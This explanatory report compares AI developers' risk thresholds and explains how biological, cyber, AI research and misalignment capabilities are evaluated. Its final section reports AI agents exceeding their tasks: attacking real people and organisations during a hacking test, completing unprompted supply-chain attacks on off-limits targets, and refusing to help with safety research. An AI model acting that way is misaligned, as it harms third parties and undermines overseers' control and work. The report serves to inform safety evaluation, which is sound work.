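The framework is a proposal for the industry and doesn't bind companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Leading Chinese companies have made more general promises of their own. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed commitments through a national industry alliance to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more transparent. They did not say which capabilities would make them stop. Many of these companies also publish their model weights, so they can't rely on classifiers or monitoring to prevent misuse.

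### The thresholds side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with basic training | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training | CCL or TCL, depending on the expected harm | Small groups with low or moderate skill can carry out complex laboratory work |
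| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | No separate threshold | Enough help to add severe expected harm | Makes severe attacks or fraud much cheaper or faster |
| AI research | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | Progress has substantially accelerated, or AI can replace a team | New abilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them |
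| Misalignment | No threshold; a High cyber rating triggers safeguards | Plausible sabotage in high-stakes settings | Stealth and situational awareness | Meta can't test models reliably or monitor them in use |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

A hypothetical model shows how much these differences matter. It can guide someone with a biology degree through making and using a known pathogen. It can break into well-defended networks, but only if a skilled person picks the route and helps when it gets stuck. It can finish AI research tasks that would take a person several days, although people choose the tasks and check the results.

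**The weapon.** OpenAI would rate the model High, and Anthropic would probably place it at CB-1, as long as the pathogen could cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind would need to estimate the expected harm. Suppose 50 groups attempt an attack, and the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent. That means one additional successful attack on average:

*50 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 1*

If an attack with this pathogen would kill 5,000 people, the model adds 5,000 expected deaths and probably reaches the CCL. If it would kill 50, the same help might only reach the TCL. The company doesn't say where "significant" harm becomes "severe", which the GovAI analyst also criticises, so help with an attack that would kill 500 could reach either level. The companies would still respond similarly in practice, because each would add or maintain safeguards before release.

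The developers' verdicts differ more on the cyberattacks. OpenAI's main example of a High model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while this model needs a person's help. OpenAI could still rate it High if the model removes some other bottleneck, for instance by letting one expert do the work of twenty. Google DeepMind's CCL covers any help that adds enough harm, whether or not a person stays in charge, so it could require a safety case for a model that OpenAI rates below High. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it would have to consider the model's hacking ability when assessing the risk of sabotage.

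OpenAI is the most likely to say that a model that reliably completes tasks lasting several days has crossed a threshold. Such a model might well be worth as much as a mid-career engineer, which would make it High in self-improvement. It would not meet Anthropic's threshold unless AI progress had also doubled, because people still direct the work. It also could not fully automate a team at Google. It might eventually reach Google DeepMind's acceleration CCL, but not on the day it finishes training, because that CCL requires the model to have already sped up progress. The headings of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describe a similar position, in which AI is automating some parts of research, people remain involved, and the whole process has not accelerated significantly.

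OpenAI's stricter verdict on research would require only tighter security. The uncertain cyber rating matters more because it determines whether OpenAI clearly needs safeguards against misalignment before using the model internally at large scale. If the model falls just short of High, OpenAI might not have to add them, even though the model can hack and work on research for days. Anthropic would have to report on the misalignment risk if staff relied on the model for sensitive work. Google DeepMind would need to test the model's stealth and situational awareness separately, because neither hacking under supervision nor finishing a long research task shows that a model can evade oversight.

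## How do developers test for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities?

To apply any of these thresholds, a developer has to estimate what a malicious person could do with its model. For biological and chemical weapons, developers have to rely on substitutes, which range from exam questions to supervised laboratory work. They can test hacking much more directly, by having a model attack a copy of a company's network and checking whether it gets in. This is the main reason the evidence about cyber capabilities is now much stronger than the evidence about biological ones.

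### Exam questions and failed experiments

The cheapest test is a set of questions about biology or chemistry with known answers. Models do very well on these. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that some models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. High scores on such tests provide little evidence of uplift.

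Troubleshooting questions, like the 200 in the invented example, are more useful. People usually learn to find faults in experiments from colleagues, so a model that can do this could replace a colleague and not just a textbook. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write these questions in technical language. An amateur may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

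A good score also means less once most models get one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model could seriously help an amateur (all the numbers here are invented). A model that could do so would pass the test 98 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the developer's estimate to about 81 percent:

*(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 81%*

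If 90 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only slightly, to about 32 percent. A fail would still be reassuring, since it would cut the estimate to about 8 percent. So an easy test can help clear a weak model, but it can't show that a strong one is dangerous.

### Experts and longer tasks

In expert red-teaming, a specialist questions the model at length, follows up on vague answers and judges whether the resulting plan would work. This can reveal mistakes that an answer key doesn't cover. But the result depends on a few people's judgement, and they have to guess what an amateur would do with the same answers.

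Outside testers also need access to the right versions of a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested variants of OpenAI's model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found the model highly capable, but the changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct step up.

SecureBio's most important finding was that an early variant, tested with the separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark, though GPT-6 Astra had refused them under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who saw only those would have missed the problem. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access, which is enough time for benchmarks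 but not for a long laboratory study.

Agentic tasks require the model to carry out work over many steps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project, modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms and planning how to check the results. In another, called EUREKA-Bench, the model devises new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately, because a method can have one without the other.

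Bio-Probe, another OpenAI test, also measures scientific judgement. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asks the model how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, which is a big advantage over older benchmarks. But the set is so small that, if these were yes-or-no questions, a model guessing at random would get at least two thirds right about 9 percent of the time. OpenAI calls both Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory.

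These newer tests are closer to what OpenAI's Critical level covers, which includes helping experts develop new threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological tests for the High and Critical levels, and the company rated the model High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi describes slightly worse results than before on the High tests and small net progress on the Critical ones. He doubts the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but isn't confident.

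There is less public evidence on chemistry. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a joint rating, but the headings for its High and Critical tests mention only biology.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Controlled trials measure uplift directly. Hong's team ran one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, were very small or short.

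The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

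The researchers decided before the trial that their main measure would be how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The rest of the results look somewhat better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference among people who attended regularly, 79.7 against 62.5 percent, was significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller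 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Assembling DNA went less well. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but didn't get them right more often, because the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

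### Why nine successes settle so little

The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 percent is too uncertain to show whether AI helped. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances by three quarters, done nothing, or more than doubled them.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio is

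*√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65*

Here 4 and 5 are the numbers of successes, and 77 and 76 are the group sizes. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5. Multiplying 0.65 by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 3.6 in either direction, or a range of 0.22 to 2.8. The published interval is slightly narrower because the researchers used a method better suited to small numbers. If 40 and 50 people had succeeded in these same groups, the ratio would still be 0.79, but the range would be only about 0.60 to 1.03.

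Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. Given the success rate they observed without AI, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. This analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers chose it after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a measure they had fixed beforehand.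 The AI models probably helped novices a little, and a very large effect on a typical task seems unlikely.

These results apply to models from mid-2025 and to the people who used them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case, since newer systems make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences and people are getting better at using AI. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks. But the trial provided a stocked laboratory and simplified some of the work, while an attacker would have to find equipment and materials and put all the steps together.

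AISI's assessment in December 2025 was more worrying. It said that models were making higher-level laboratory expertise accessible to laypeople. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trial, because a novice can get much further with AI's help and still fail to finish.

### The evidence for CB-1 and against CB-2

Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. It applied CB-1 as a precaution, mostly because quick tests could no longer rule out the danger. The trial with 153 novices would not have settled the matter, because even with a precise estimate of 1.4, people could still disagree about what counts as "significant" help.

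A trial with novices is of little use for CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams that lack only a rare specialist. A direct test would require such a team and a harmless problem about as hard as developing a new weapon. Researchers also couldn't write an answer key in advance for work that nobody has done.

Tests such as Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench are a more plausible approach because they require judgement or new methods where there is no published answer. But a model could predict experimental results well and still miss a practical problem that a specialist would spot at once. The case that the model has not reached CB-2 therefore relies heavily on expert judgement about what it still lacks. If Anthropic were as cautious about CB-2 as it was about CB-1, it would treat CB-2 as reached without waiting for proof.

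### Hacking exercises with a clock

Tests of hacking also start with short problems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Scoring needs no expert judgement because the model either finds the text or doesn't. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts.

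AISI also estimates how long a cyber expert would need for each of a set of similar tasks, and then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

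The difference is large over a year:

*2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8, but 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9*

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Testers can't find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80 percent unless some tasks are long enough for the model to fail.

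The doubling times are uncertain for other reasons too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. To compare models over time, it also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the newest models can do. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's results for software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months.

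### From weak networks to hardened ones

Real attacks require many steps across many computers, and a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI therefore builds simulated networks. One of them, a company network called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. "Zero Energy", the hardest, is a company network with much stronger defences.

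| Date reported | Model | Network | Runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
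| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Including unfinished runs, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The rise from three to six completed runs in May is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 combined runs succeeded, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18 percent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because the earlier version had failed to complete that network.

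Both networks were easy targets. They had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model started with access to the network. Setting off an alarm had no consequences. In April, AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI built the Zero Energy network with design help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to prepare, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

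AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. An unrelated fault had cut one GPT-6 Astra run short, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains. Twelve successes in 12 runs are much better evidence than three in 10. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time:

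*0.78^12 ≈ 5%*

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But a company's security team would have a long time to notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Zero Energy had no such team, only automated protection on its computers, and AISI had to leave some standard Windows defences off for technical reasons.

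A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, though the models had no login details. This makes the result weaker evidence that the models could break in from outside. The error matters less for judging what they could do once inside, since real intruders often begin with some access. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from inside separately.

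The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured the models' capability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better tools or help from a person could improve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

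In July 2026, AISI found that downloadable models, which attackers can run without safeguards, were closer to the best models on its cyber tests than in 2025, when they trailed by 6 to 10 months. It warned that this didn't show whether downloadable models would match the later jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Finding flaws in real software

Simulated networks still leave out much of what makes real targets difficult. The most direct test is whether a model can find unknown flaws in software that people use and build working attacks that exploit them. If it succeeds, the testers know the attack works on at least that software. They also have to tell the software's makers in time for them to fix the flaws.

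OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level because of internal results and expert assessments. It set out its evidence for the rating three and a half weeks later in *Path to Astra*.

The first piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

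Experts then led tests on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. The browser attack could take over the computer when someone opened a file, and the operating system attack could turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI ran its tests with the access it gives approved security professionals, without the restrictions most customers face.

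This is strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software, much stronger than a high score on questions about hacking. It is less clear that Astra meets the whole definition of Critical. A model can meet it by attacking "many" hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI described only a few successes and didn't explain how much the experts contributed, though it may have further evidence that it can't safely publish. A model can also meet the definition by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result in December is better evidence of that, because AISI gave the models a goal and no help, and they developed their own methods.

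Later tests suggest further progress. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved full attacks in 53.5 percent of attempts on Chrome and V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The flaws were newer when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, so part of the improvement could come from descriptions of them in GPT-6.2 Astra's training data, if that data is more recent.

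That objection doesn't apply to previously unknown flaws. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit such flaws in widely used systems, including one that exposed private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model in its tests broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

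## How do developers test whether AI can do AI research or act against instructions?

Developers give research automation its own threshold because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of every dangerous ability, such as helping someone grow a pathogen or break into a network, perhaps faster than anyone can build safeguards. OpenAI warned in its 2023 framework that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

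Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, told Transformer that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest advances in AI today. A company with AI systems as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers suggest that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast. At ten times the speed, a safeguard that takes a year to build would have to work despite ten years of progress at today's pace.

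### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI can do by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It relies on estimates or earlier trial runs for the others. A model then gets six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a method Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out in steps. One way to write the curve is

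*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

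METR's time horizon has doubled about every 7 months over the long run, but its growth has sped up recently. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are close to 4 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 7 months, eightfold if it doubles every 4 months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

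In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. This is a small change, because if horizons double every four months, models make up a 20 percent loss in about six weeks. The limits of METR's tasks are a bigger problem. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks.

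As with the hacking tasks, there are too few long tasks to measure the horizon precisely. METR's January update raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. To simplify, suppose that all 31 take a person 16 hours, that a model succeeds on 60 percent of them, and that *k* is 1. The formula then gives a horizon of 24 hours. But with so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 43 to 77 percent, which gives a horizon of about 12 to 54 hours. If a model solves nearly every task, the estimated horizon depends mostly on the shape METR chose for the curve.

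Even a precise time horizon would not show whether AI can do research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it timed knew no more about them than a new employee would. In follow-up work, METR found that models did much worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. A researcher also has to choose a worthwhile question and notice when an exciting result is caused by a bug.

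### How much of the research does AI do?

Companies can also look at how much of their own staff's work involves AI. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

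Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, counting only work rated AL4. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI grade AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

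The rise is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings, but it doesn't tell us how much faster research is going. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

*1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

times as fast. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would speed up by only about 35 percent. Some of the remaining work may be hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating to acquire scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The formula is also too pessimistic in one way, because AI can run experiments that staff would never have had time for.

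OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this help is still useful, but it is far from the AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028.

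In an outside experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both case studies. Repeating one case study with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases are limited evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both built stronger models since, but the results suggest that AI is better at engineering than at scientific judgement. The time horizon and the automation index could both miss this difference.

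### Has progress already doubled?

In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached its threshold for automated research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said AI had made the work significantly faster, but probably less than twice as fast as without AI.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report in May and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

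METR gathered better evidence during 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and found that the number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

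Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress hasn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. He thinks that argument fails when you include the three stronger internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval doesn't cover every choice METR could have made in its analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. In addition, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster.

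It is even harder to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method like the one used for these models can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably also mattered a lot in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, events like a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

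Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects in informal Slack polls. People using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. The reported gains could be roughly right even if the overall speed-up is much smaller. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of only 1.85.

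People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI was doubling the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated their gains.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, because of the redactions that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Taken at face value, and with the pace at twice its old level, the estimate means that progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before:

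*1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2*

AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). This is less than double, so Anthropic's August statement could still be true in October. But under the company's policy, AI need only plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in pace, and METR's estimate seems to meet that condition if the doubling is real.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy. METR's official view is more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Models can cross the threshold while the risk is still low because Anthropic designed it as an early warning.

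UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report on the share prospectus Anthropic amended in November. According to the report, the company told investors that it might soon reach the threshold, but that it was still evaluating the data and had not found that any current model had done so. It warned that AI could speed up model development so much that the company could not build and test safety measures fast enough. It also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately, and might miss one again.

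Companies usually list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning alone is modest evidence that the threshold is near. The admission about past delays is more useful, because nobody can confirm a change of pace until after it has happened. OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement has the same weakness.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

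METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

As AI takes over more of the research, developers also need to know whether it stays within its instructions. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An agent that goes beyond its task there could affect the company's code, its experiments or the next model.

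Propensity tests try to measure how readily a model will act against instructions. Testers give the model an ordinary task along with an opportunity to do something it shouldn't, and count how often it takes the opportunity. Unlike a capability test result, the count means little if anyone asks for the behaviour or if the model has worked out that the situation is fake.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. Nexairi Mentis reports that the institute found no confirmed sabotage, and that the models could not reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview, an early version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, frequently refused to help with safety research. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, but would still be a nuisance for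 a company that plans to rely on AI for safety work. The institute pointed out significant limits in its method, and the models are now several generations old.

The institute found more alarming evidence by accident in the summer of 2026, when it ran a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents attacked real people and organisations as well as the simulated targets. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions but knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI says its model was responsible for two, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5 if OpenAI and the institute count them the same way.

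The test conditions made such actions more likely. According to OpenAI, its model's instructions named the simulated networks it could attack and several systems that were off limits. The institute had switched off the model's cyber classifiers to measure its full ability, and had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. But it had not explicitly told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

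The institute attributes the behaviour to the agent persistently pursuing the objective it had been given, SecurityBrief UK reports. This is less sinister than a model having secret aims of its own, though the effect on the people it attacks is the same. One might also expect this behaviour from research agents, which get difficult goals and a lot of freedom in how to reach them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that same summer.

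Calculating a rate from those 19 actions would require knowing how many chances the models had. In September, AISI published results from a test of how often a model acts this way, using only simulated targets. The test covered supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off. Astra completed such an attack, unprompted and on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported.

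Customers get a version of Astra with the classifiers on, so these figures don't measure the rate in ordinary use. They also combine propensity with capability, because a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. If Sol had started an attack in 30 percent of runs but finished only a fifth of those attacks, its rate would be 6 percent, even though it was as likely as Astra to exceed its task. Completed attacks should matter to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model, whatever the cause, but improving its training would require knowing whether its propensity or its capability had changed.

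In one of OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Sol often went beyond the authorised target and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket complained that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering results from outside testers, though the system card included them.

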